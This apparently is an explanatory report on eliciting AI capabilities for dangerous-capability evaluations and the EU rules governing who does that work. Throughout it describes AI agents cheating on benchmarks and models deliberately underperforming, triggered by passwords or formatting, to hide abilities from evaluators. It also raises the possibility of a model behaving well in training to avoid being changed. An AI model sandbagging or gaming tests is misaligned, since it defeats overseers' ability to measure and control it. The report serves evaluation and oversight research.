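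The SWE-bench cases show that adaptation and cheating can depend on the same access. CAISI allowed internet connections so that agents could install software the tasks required, but o3 also used its connection to download the repaired code. Without internet access, some tasks would have been impossible, like the puzzle in the 2025 exercise that needed a file from the internet.

What counts as cheating also depends on the threat. On CVE-Bench, GPT-4o was supposed to make a server unresponsive by exploiting a particular software flaw, but instead it kept sending the server random data until it went down. A real attacker might be satisfied with that, but the result does not show that the model can exploit the flaw. By contrast, an attacker would have no published walkthrough to follow for a target that no one has attacked before.

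CAISI found that successful cheating was fairly rare on most of its tests, though attempts were much more common. All 14 models it checked on Cybench tried at least once to guess a flag, and none succeeded. Its search may have missed some cases, and the models were from 2025 or earlier. METR's difficulty in measuring GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that low rates for older models don't reliably predict the rates for newer ones.

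Lu and colleagues made a task impossible to do honestly by withholding the access key that the agents needed to call a language model. In seven of eight trials, the model building the agent broke the rules. With the key available, their checks flagged five runs for attempted cheating, but no attempt raised a score because the answers were on a separate machine. UK AISI's permissive cyber tests of July 2026 led to unsanctioned actions outside the test.

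These errors especially distort comparisons between models. A weaker model may score too low because it never finds its tools, while a stronger one may score too high because it finds the answers as well as the tools. Both errors widen the apparent gap between the models, even though they had the same machine and instructions.

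## Deliberately low scores and who could produce them

The very low scores without instructions in ClawsBench came mainly from poor adaptation, but a model that had learned to hide its ability might have left the same records. A low score can have three causes: the model lacks the ability, the test set-up gets in its way, or the developer or the model lowered the score on purpose. Lowering a score on purpose is called strategic underperformance, or sandbagging. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as exhibiting a capability if it gives good answers in the test, and as possessing it if some reasonable prompt would bring out good answers. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the capability itself. For a translation test, telling the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but giving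 it a French–English dictionary is not. A capability is hidden from an evaluator who doesn't know a prompt that works.

By these definitions, a faulty set-up and deliberate concealment have the same result, because in both cases the model has a capability it does not show. An evaluator who finds a better prompt or format learns that the score was too low, but not why. Showing that the model lacks an ability is even harder, since an untried prompt might bring it out.

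### Kimi K3.1 Pro: a real reduction in ability

A developer can also lower a score openly by making the model less capable. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. It planned to publish the weights, so it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to avoid extending what freely available models can do. In Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained on the uncut data and 33.3% for the older Kimi K3 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

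The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but erased only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. By Moonshot's count, they also left the model slightly behind another open-weight model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which solved 85.7% of tasks.

The score of 81% is not strategic underperformance, because people can download the same model that was tested, and Moonshot disclosed both the cuts and their effect. Releasing a model that scored 81% for evaluators and 90.5% for users would have been deceptive.

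Outsiders can test the public weights, but only Moonshot has the version without the cuts, so outsiders cannot confirm how much the cuts reduced the model's hacking ability. They could train the released model on hacking material and measure how much training it needs to catch up. If a few examples were enough, most of the ability was probably still there.

Leaving material out of training is probably a more thorough way to remove an ability than suppressing it afterwards. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that shallow unlearning methods can leave an ability hidden in the model, so a developer could produce a misleadingly low score by mistake. However, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training on top, so whatever K3 had learned about hacking is probably still in the weights.

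### Password-locked models

To test whether a method recovers hidden ability, researchers need to know how much ability is hidden. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore trained "password-locked" models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They measured each model's true score with the password, then tried to reach that score without it.

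Further training usually recovered the hidden performance. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, one good worked example was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. Training on one subject often recovered performance in others too, even when each subject had its own password. When the examples came from a weaker model and were often wrong, the locked model improved less, however many examples the researchers used.

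They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to score the model's attempts. This recovered most of the performance in programming and explaining errors in code. It did worse in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a model so weak that it rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

Greenblatt and colleagues used small models and added most of the locks late in training. In a toy experiment, models that had learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock. The method also doesn't measure how much a model would benefit from better tools or a better harness.

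More capable models can underperform without special training. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites work by van der Weij and colleagues in which leading models did worse on evaluations of dangerous capabilities while keeping their general performance. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment that gave models a target score on a general-knowledge test. The models that reasoned well and followed instructions closely were the easiest to steer to a low score.

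### A contest to find the models that underperform

Taylor and colleagues, from UK AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether evaluators could both detect and recover hidden ability. One team prepared five models, and another had to work out which ones were underperforming and on which tests. The investigating team had 160 hours in the first round. In the second round, it had 80 more hours and could also train the models.

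Two of the models deliberately scored below their ability. Cedar performed like a much smaller Llama model on most tests unless it received a password. Oak underperformed only on capture-the-flag puzzles, when triggered by the indentation of the tool descriptions. The other three models did not deliberately underperform. Baobab and Maple had odd habits meant to mislead the investigators, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages. Yew was an ordinary small model that the first team had padded to look larger.

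In the first round, the investigators judged only Oak correctly. They suspected all three honest models and concluded that Cedar was the only model fit for deployment. In the second round, training exposed Cedar and cleared Maple. But the investigators ran out of time before they could train Oak on the hacking puzzles, and they lowered their suspicion of it. They finished with two correct answers out of five.

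| Method | Cedar | Oak | Honest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the test records | Nothing suspicious | Repeated failed tool calls, but inconclusive | Many false alarms |
| Trying different prompts | Smaller gains than some honest models | 8 points on the hacking puzzles | Some gained as much or more, even from irrelevant prompts |
| Probes: classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity | Strong signal on many tests | No useful signal | False alarms, for example on double negatives |
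| Training on one correct solution | Full recovery | About 35 points on the hacking puzzles, tried only after the contest | Gains on some tests, including 10 points for Baobab on GPQA Diamond |
| Training to stop refusals | No gain | No gain | No gain |

Cedar had learned to reproduce the smaller model's probabilities for each next piece of text, so it made the mistakes a weaker model makes, and its written answers didn't reveal that it was underperforming. The investigators took Yew's ordinary mistakes for deliberate ones because they expected more from a model of its apparent size. In an easier practice contest, where the models had learned to underperform from written instructions, the investigators caught one of two and raised no false alarms.

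Training recovered the hidden ability in both models, but the gain was a poor measure of how much they had hidden. Oak gained about 35 points from training but only 13 from the right indentation. Training can also bring out an ability that nobody has hidden, or teach a new one, as Baobab's gain suggests. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train on examples of the test itself to remove any underperformance, whether or not they can detect it.

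One contest with a single team of investigators can't establish how often these methods fail. Cedar and Oak had learned exactly when to underperform. A model that had to reason about when to do so might be easier to catch, or it might adapt and resist the training.

### Evidence inside the model and in its mistakes

In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) looked for changes inside models when they underperform. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that move information between positions in the text. The researchers recorded the heads' activity in four models, first with instructions to answer correctly and then with instructions that gave the model a reason to fail. Within groups of heads whose activity normally varies together, it did so less closely when the model was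 failing.

Switching off the heads that had lost the most links recovered more of the hidden performance than switching off randomly chosen heads. It lowered the models' honest scores by at most 1.25 points. The researchers also trained only the selected heads and compared this with other methods. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, the general-knowledge test.

| Model | Instructed to fail | Five worked examples in the prompt | Random noise added to the weights | Light fine-tuning | Training the selected heads |
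|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24 | 16 | 33 | 65 | 71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27 | 73 | 56 | 57 | 70 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 47 | 51 | 46 | 60 | 64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17 | 20 | 41 | 74 | 77 |

The same five examples nearly tripled Qwen's score and lowered Mistral's. The methods ranked differently on two password-locked Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 study by Hofstätter and colleagues. Five examples in the prompt gave scores of 58% and 51%, and training the selected heads gave 52% for both models. Full fine-tuning gave only 28% and 18%, and noise gave about 16% for both.

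Fine-tuning did much worse here than in the earlier studies. This may be because Niyigaba and colleagues used few training examples for multiple-choice questions, where Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds. An evaluator who tried only one of these methods could miss much of the hidden ability.

Noise also worked less well on models trained to underperform than on models instructed to. Taylor and colleagues found that noise usually doubled the scores of instructed models. For the trained models, Cedar and Oak, the best score with noise was on average 9% above the original where they were underperforming and 4% above it where they were performing well. A method that works on models instructed to underperform may therefore not work on models trained to do so.

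Psychologists use forced-choice questions to test whether someone is faking an impairment, and *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies the idea to language models. On 100 questions with four options each, a person who guesses will get about 25 right, and 16 or fewer only about 2% of the time. A score that low suggests that the person knows the right answers and is avoiding them. When instructed to fail, the small models in the study favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. *Option-Order Randomisation* reports that Llama-3-8B chose E or F 58% of the time.

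Larger models may be different. When Niyigaba and colleagues instructed Llama 3.3 70B to fail, it scored 6.5% on science questions that mostly have four options, where guessing would score about 25%. Unless many of its answers were unreadable, it must have recognised the correct ones and avoided them. But checking for below-chance scores would miss a model that aims for a mediocre score or imitates a weaker model, as Cedar did, because it has no reason to score below chance.

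### Two purposes of elicitation

In elicitation, the evaluator's team can play the part of someone misusing the model, using prompts, tools and extra training. The result is convincing if the team has at least as much skill, time and money as the attackers it represents. OpenAI did this kind of elicitation when it retrained gpt-oss. It doesn't matter here whether the training uncovers an ability or teaches it, because an attacker with the weights could do either. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the team would need to find out how little skill, time and money someone would need to undo Moonshot's cuts.

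Elicitation can also guard against a model that behaves differently once deployed. In that case, an ordinary request from a user might bring out an ability that never appeared in the test. The evaluator needs to know what the model can do when it makes a full effort, and may try to secure that effort by training. For this to work, three things have to be true:

- A model that holds back on the test also holds back on the training tasks. Oak did not. Training it on other tasks did nothing for its score on the hacking puzzles.
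- The training rewards full effort. Imitating weak examples does not, as Greenblatt and colleagues found. The problem will grow as models surpass the people who write the examples, or do best with methods that people would not use.
- The training removes the underperformance. Reinforcement learning has nothing to reward if the model never succeeds. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model might perform well during training to avoid being changed, and then hold back elsewhere.

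If a model deliberately underperforms on every task, ordinary training is more likely to remove the habit. After training on one science question, Cedar improved by 17 points on the hacking puzzles. Underperforming on a single task avoids this but may leave one suspiciously low score among otherwise strong ones. Evaluators will notice it only if they know what score to expect, and for a new kind of ability they may have no way to tell.

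### Who could lower the score

#### The developer

A developer benefits from a low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation if a high score would delay a release or require expensive safeguards. The developer controls the training, the version it submits and often the recommended harness, so it has more ways to lower the score than anyone else.

A developer could train its model to fail the test, a possibility METR raised in its 2024 guidelines. Greenblatt and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen hiding its cars' high emissions from auditors. Such a scheme would leave evidence inside the company, because someone has to prepare the training data and run the training. Outside evaluators would have their best chance of finding it if they could train the model themselves. After release, users might notice that the model can do things it failed to do in the tests.

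Doing too little elicitation is easier and leaves only a list of settings as evidence. Even if an outside evaluator later gets a higher score, the list doesn't show why the developer chose those settings, as with OpenAI's basic harnesses for gpt-oss.

#### The evaluator

An outside evaluator usually has no reason to want a low score. But an evaluator that depends on a developer for access might prefer not to find a danger, and a government might want a foreign rival's model to look weak. None of the tests described above produced evidence that an evaluator acted on either motive.

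An evaluator that runs the tests controls the harness, the limits, the parser and the treatment of broken runs. Its choices are easier to check than a developer's training, because anyone with the code, the logs and access to the model can repeat the test. The developer is best placed to notice a problem, since it can compare the results with its own. It will probably complain about a low score that makes its product look weak, but it has little reason to complain about a low score for dangerous capabilities. In those tests, a second evaluator may be the only party with the means and the motive to find a mistake.

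#### The model

A model benefits from a low score only if it has goals that a high score would threaten. *Propensities Please* (2026) sets up such a situation by instructing a model to pursue the goal of helping as many users as possible. The model has already answered ten questions correctly on a test of dangerous capabilities, and one more correct answer will lead to training that removes the ability. The instructions also tell it to underperform covertly, so a model that did so would not be acting entirely on its own initiative. There is some evidence that models do this without being told to. Niyigaba and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Meinke and colleagues that observed it in controlled settings.

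When someone else adapts the model to the evaluation, the model controls only its own output. It controls much more when it has to find or build its own tools, and a badly written search tool could then be either an honest mistake or a deliberate way to fail. If the model needs to reason about failing, an evaluator who can read its written reasoning may find the plan there. Someone with access to the weights can also inspect the model's internal activity or train it further.

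*Propensities Please* points out that underperformance is hard to establish when nobody knows the model's true ability. If the model adapted itself to the evaluation, a second run with a set-up repaired by someone else at least makes the tools a less likely cause of a low score.

### Whether an unfamiliar format hides failure or reveals the test

Taylor and colleagues' contest provides some evidence that format problems can hide a model's deliberate underperformance. Oak often underperformed on the hacking puzzles by making tool calls that failed. The investigators noticed this but could not draw a firm conclusion, because an honest small Llama model made similar mistakes. Oak's failures would have looked even more ordinary in a harness that often misreads tool calls. An evaluator who marks every formatting failure as incorrect allows a model to hide underperformance this way. Repairing such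 failures whatever their cause, as METR's guidelines recommend, prevents much of this.

The format can also be the trigger. Oak underperformed when the tool descriptions had their usual indentation and did better when the indentation changed. Greenblatt and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the password with differences in formatting. In both studies, the researchers trained the trigger into the model on purpose. Their results show that a developer could make a model fail in the format evaluators normally use, but they are not evidence that any developer has done so.

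A model without such training might treat an unfamiliar format as a sign of a test, but this is conjecture. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) provides some indirect support. Models underperformed more when given prompts designed to make them more aware of being evaluated. Programming was an exception, because the models wrote in their reasoning that they intended to fail and then produced correct code. A strange tool format is a much weaker hint than those prompts, and models also encounter unusual software in ordinary use. A familiar format might hide the test from a model, as METR suspected happened with GPT-5 in Codex.

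Running the same tasks in more than one format guards against both problems. If the scores differ, evaluators could look for the cause by giving the model harmless tasks of similar difficulty with the same tools. A faulty parser should disrupt those tasks too, whereas a model like Oak would do badly mainly on the dangerous ones. This comparison would not expose a model like Cedar, which also underperforms on harmless tasks.

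## Rules and proposals for dividing the work

Running a test in several formats takes time and knowledge of the model, and a developer that would benefit from a low score has little reason to do it voluntarily. The European Union has rules on how much of this work a developer must do and what it must give outside evaluators.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet those duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on dangerous capabilities, along with a statement by the chairs who drafted that part. They assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

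A company that signs the Code must use state-of-the-art elicitation in its full risk assessments. Its techniques must minimise under-elicitation and the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for example by underperforming on purpose. The Code's examples include changing the harness, tools, prompts and computing budget, and training the model further. It sets two minimum standards:

- The developer must match the elicitation ability of the people who might misuse the model in the scenarios of harm it has identified.
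- The developer must match the conditions in which it expects people to use the model. This includes the harness and tools of products it plans for the model, and of products that already use similar models.

These standards can call for different harnesses. Ordinary use of a coding model might involve Claude Code or Codex, while misuse might involve a harness that professional hackers wrote for themselves. If the developer plans to publish the weights, matching a skilled attacker also requires retraining the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. But the developer writes the misuse scenarios itself, so it could lower the standard by assuming attackers with little skill or money.

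The people who run the evaluations need adequate access to the model, including a version with few safeguards where appropriate. They also need information such as the system prompt, relevant training data and earlier results. For most risks and methods, the Code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum to design or adapt the tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The computing budget must allow repeat runs, and engineers must be available to fix bugs and refusals that make the model look weaker than it is. Fixing these problems resembles METR's treatment of spurious failures, but the Code has no rule for scoring failures the engineers miss.

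#### What outside evaluators get

The developer must also bring in independent evaluators and give them the same kinds of access, information, time and support. Under the Code, outside evaluators therefore adapt the model to their own tests, using what the developer provides. If the developer searches early and finds nobody qualified, it may go ahead without them, but it must account for the added uncertainty when it judges the risk.

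The developer may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an outside evaluator's test runs without permission. This rule prevents the developer from training on secret questions, but also from noticing when the evaluator's software misreads the model's tool calls. The evaluator can help the developer find such errors by sending it records from a few harmless tasks that use the same tools.

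Under the Code, a developer does not need outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the old one on a set of quick benchmarks. If the benchmark harness suits the old model but misreads the new one's tool calls, the new model may score lower for that reason alone, and the developer may then skip the outside evaluation that could have exposed this adaptation fault. The Code reduces this risk by requiring a safety margin for measurement error. It also rules out the exemption if the developer has other reasons to think the new model is more dangerous.

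#### What the developer must report

The developer sends a report on each model to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces these rules. The report must explain how the developer elicited the model's abilities and scored the tests, and what access each evaluation team had. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

Five samples can reveal a common fault but may miss a rarer one. In the earlier invented example, the harness broke 25% of model B's runs, so five random runs would include at least one broken run about 76% of the time (1 − 0.75⁵). For model A, with 10% broken runs, the chance is about 41%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it would need a reason to suspect a problem.

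The public may learn much less than the AI Office. The developer has to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and may remove commercially sensitive details. The AI Office could therefore find out that two companies tested their models in very different harnesses, while outside readers saw only the conclusions.

### Legal force in Europe and the United States

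The European Commission describes the Code as voluntary. Signing it does not prove that a company complies with the AI Act, and a company that does not sign must meet its legal duties another way. A developer could therefore ignore the Code's wording on elicitation and still argue that its own methods satisfy the law.

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained powers to enforce the underlying duties. It can evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). It can also fine a company for refusing a request for information.

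Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Companies with systemic-risk models got additional questions. Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed incidents in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. These requests covered external evaluation among other subjects, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. In November, the Commission was still asking the two companies for more details (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers such incidents.

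Checking a developer's elicitation properly would mean repeating some of it, and the Commission has few people to do that. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the Commission's evaluation unit at 36 staff. The Code's chairs had called for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups argue that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations and that the EU should be able to verify companies' evaluation results.

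US state laws leave this work to the developer's discretion. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, mainly require developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. California also requires large developers to disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators took part in their risk assessments. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. None of these requirements specifies who should adapt a model or sets a standard for elicitation. But if a developer makes promises about elicitation in its published framework, an auditor can check whether it kept them.

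### What each level of access allows

The Code does not specify how much access is "appropriate". *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels, AL1 to AL3, which combine access to the model with information about it. The last column of the table applies these levels to adaptation.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | Adaptation it can do |
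|---|---|---|
| AL1 | The model's outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning, and minimal information | Connect tools, write prompts and parsers, set limits and try several harnesses, but find the model's preferred formats by trial and error |
| AL2 | Also some internal data, such as the probabilities of possible next words, and substantial information | Match the developer's settings and try to reproduce its scores, if the information includes them |
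| AL3 | Full access to the model's internals, the ability to train it and comprehensive information | Train the model to use an unfamiliar format, stop refusing or reveal abilities it has hidden |

Charnock and colleagues suggest that AL1 may suit minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 large gains in capability, and AL3 cases where the decision to release a model depends on the result. They match the levels to the three standards of appropriateness in the Code, with AL1 as current "best practice". However, the Code expects outside evaluators to use state-of-the-art elicitation, and it lists further training among the methods. An evaluator at AL1 cannot train the model, so it could not have used the method that worked best on Cedar and Oak, the two models that underperformed on purpose.

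Information about a model is often more useful than access to its internals for fixing ordinary adaptation faults. For gpt-oss, a one-page list of tools would have helped more than next-word probabilities. Evaluators should therefore report what they were told about the model separately from what they could do with it. Charnock and colleagues' taxonomy makes this possible because it separates model access, information and time before combining them into levels.

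Time also limits what an evaluator can do with its access. The Code's 20 business days are close to the month that METR had hoped would be enough for its own procedure. But Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator with so little time will mostly have to use the harness it already has.

#### Secrets and dependence

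Developers have reason to limit access because next-word probabilities can help outsiders work out a model's size and design, and because an evaluator that works for several companies might carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues suggest controlled interfaces that let evaluators analyse a model without receiving its weights, along with temporary accounts and supervised rooms for reading documents. These take staff time to set up, but a dedicated contact person could reduce the burden. Charnock and colleagues conclude that existing safeguards can probably handle both problems.

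Secrecy is a weak objection to sharing most adaptation information. Developers already publish tool formats and recommended settings so that customers can use their models, as OpenAI did with harmony. Secrecy is a stronger objection to sharing training data, and to sharing internal harnesses that give a company an advantage over its competitors.

Greater access can also make an evaluator more dependent on the developer. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluators, partly because it cannot stop a developer from using future access as leverage over a current evaluation. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back may hesitate to complain that it got too little information.

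The European Commission is considering "embedded evaluation", in which outside evaluators get access similar to an employee's over an extended period. Its *Call for participants*, published in November 2026, announces a workshop on the subject. An embedded evaluator could watch the developer's engineers use their own harness and ask about a failed tool call the same day. The Commission has not yet decided how long evaluators should stay, what they may publish or when a company may remove material. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose their methods and the access they had.

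### Guidance for evaluators and developers

The UK AI Security Institute developed its elicitation checklist over two months to make its own teams' experiments easier to reproduce and compare. Researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis, run a pilot study and prevent test answers from leaking into the material they use for tuning. They then look for and fix serious failures, check that the model uses its tools properly and work through the prompting methods that could raise its score. The institute treats the more intuitive parts of this work as evolving norms.

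The baseline lets evaluators measure how much the adaptation changed the score. Researchers also report the methods that did not help, so that colleagues don't repeat them and outsiders have some evidence of how hard the team tried. But the checklist is for evaluators, so it cannot require a developer to tell them about a special tool format.

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, covers assessments by developers and leaves out those by third parties. It recommends several runs with varied prompts, and checks on whether a low score comes from refusals or deliberate underperformance rather than a lack of ability. A misread tool call is another possible cause, and a developer can look for all three causes in the same transcripts.

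The Forum also describes comparing a new model with an older one that the developer has judged safe. It recommends using the same prompting techniques on both models and testing them at similar stages of development. This keeps the comparison fair if the techniques suit both models. If the new model learned a different way to call tools, using the same techniques can make it look safer than it is. The same problem can arise under the Code's exemption for similar models.

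Another recommendation is to separate the people who assess a model from those who develop it, so that the assessors are more objective. Developers usually know the training format best, so the separation should apply to judging the results, and the two groups should still share technical information freely.

### Four ways to divide the work

The guidance covers how each side should do its part but does not settle whose harness should produce the score. Zhang and colleagues propose that evaluators disclose the harness behind every score. The table compares this proposal with three other options based on practices that some evaluators and developers have tried.

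| Arrangement | Cost | How someone could abuse it | Comparability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the whole harness | Low for one harness, high if every model runs in several | Choose a weak or flattering harness and describe it truthfully | Readers can see differences in method but cannot correct for them |
| Publish the developer's score beside one from a reference harness | Two sets of runs | The developer makes little effort when a low score suits it | Good for the reference scores, poor for the developers' scores |
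| Give the developer's harness to the evaluator | Moderate, mainly integration and support | The developer keeps a better harness back | Limited, because each model has a different harness |
| Pay a second team to beat the first score | High, because the team repeats much of the elicitation | The team cheats, or the payer picks a weak team | Poor, unless every model gets a similar challenge |

#### Disclosing the harness

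Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent's score on long tasks is not valid for comparing models unless readers know which harness produced it. They accept two kinds of comparison. A locked-harness protocol runs every model in one specified harness, as CAISI does, and gives a ranking that holds only for that harness. A factorial protocol runs every model in several harnesses and divides the variation in scores into the parts due to the model, the harness, and the interaction between them, which is how well particular models suit particular harnesses.

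Li and colleagues' results on the 63 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4 can illustrate the calculation.

| Tasks solved | OpenHands | PI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 19 | 27.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 38 | 34.5 |
| Average | 33.5 | 28.5 | 31 |

The four scores average 31, with a variance of 54.5. Each model's average is 3.5 tasks from 31, so the models contribute 3.5², or 12.25. Each harness's average is 2.5 tasks from 31, so the harnesses contribute 6.25. The other 36, about two thirds of the total, is interaction, which depends on how model and harness are paired, but it includes some chance variation because Li and colleagues counted one run per task. The example probably exaggerates the usual pattern, because these two harnesses had the largest contrast of the four that both models used, but it still shows why a single ranking can mislead.

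CAISI compared 35 models, and a factorial protocol with three harnesses would take 105 sets of runs instead of 35. An evaluator with few staff could use several harnesses on a sample of tasks and run the full test only where the sample shows a large interaction.

Publishing a harness in full can also be dangerous, because good software for finding and exploiting flaws would help attackers as well as evaluators. For ordinary tools, secrecy may offer little protection, since GLM-5.2 built a useful set of search tools for under $40. Secrecy is easier to justify when a harness contains specialised procedures that a model could not easily work out for itself. In those cases, the evaluator could give the complete code to a regulator and publish only a description, the budgets and a digital fingerprint of the files. The regulator could later use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had replaced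 the code.

#### Two scores side by side

One option is to publish two scores for each model. The developer would report its best result, and an outside body would test the same model in a reference harness. ARC Prize already publishes two labelled scores for some models, including GPT-6 Astra. Readers could compare models by their reference scores and use the developer's score as evidence of what a model can do with better support. The evaluator needs only one harness for all models, so the option suits an institute with little time.

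A large gap would be a reason for both sides to look for the cause, but for them to find it, the developer has to report its token budget, number of attempts and exact model version. Otherwise the gap could remain as hard to explain as the one between OpenAI's and Epoch's scores for o3.

The option works best when the developer wants a high score. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a developer might do no more than match the reference result, and two low scores would then look like agreement. The developer's score would be more convincing if the evaluator could inspect records of the elicitation the developer tried.

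#### Handing over the developer's harness

OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up Codex for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a step towards this option. The evaluator spends less time working out the model's tool formats and can choose its own tasks and budgets. A private handover also avoids publishing a strong harness, and a confidentiality agreement protects the developer's trade secrets, but outsiders may be unable to repeat the test.

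The developer could hand over its public product and keep a better internal version. METR asked OpenAI for an assurance that it was not doing this, and evaluators could make such a statement a standard requirement. The developer's statement would complement the evaluators' own declaration under METR's 2024 guidelines, because the developer may know of an improvement that the evaluators do not. In the EU, the AI Office could ask the same question in a formal request, and a company that refused to answer would risk a fine.

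The evaluator should also run some of the tasks in its own harness, in case the model has learned to underperform in the developer's harness or simply does better in another.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants outside assessors to give it time to fix the problems they find before they publish. This delay can protect users from a newly discovered weakness, and the developer may also spot mistakes in the test. But the developer has more reason to point out a mistake that exaggerated a danger than one that concealed it, so its corrections may tend to make the model look safer. The evaluator can counter this by publishing both the original and the corrected score, with the reason for each change.

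#### Paying a second team

METR's 2024 guidelines favoured having a second team try to beat the first score. A bonus for success would give that team a reason to look for a higher score, which the developer and a busy first evaluator may lack when a low score is convenient. A second team could also find an untried method that the other three options can all miss.

The bonus conflicts with the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, which rules out any payment that depends on an embedded evaluator's findings. The Code also requires independent evaluators to be financially independent of the developer. A government or a shared fund could pay instead, and could treat the second team as a challenger whose claims an independent evaluator checks. The challenger would have good reason to exaggerate. It might tune its harness to the test questions, find published answers or count real failures as spurious,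 so the independent evaluator should rerun the winning method on unseen tasks and read the transcripts.

The second team's failure to beat the score is reassuring only if the team was skilled and had enough time, access and computing power. Its report should describe all four, along with the methods it tried. In a test of misuse, the team's skill and resources should at least match those of the attackers in the developer's scenarios.

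A second team could double the time before release, so it makes most sense when a plausible improvement in the score would change a decision. It would probably not have changed METR's conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, because the model was far below the level that worried METR. For a model just below a threshold, a gain of a few points could determine whether the developer must add safeguards.
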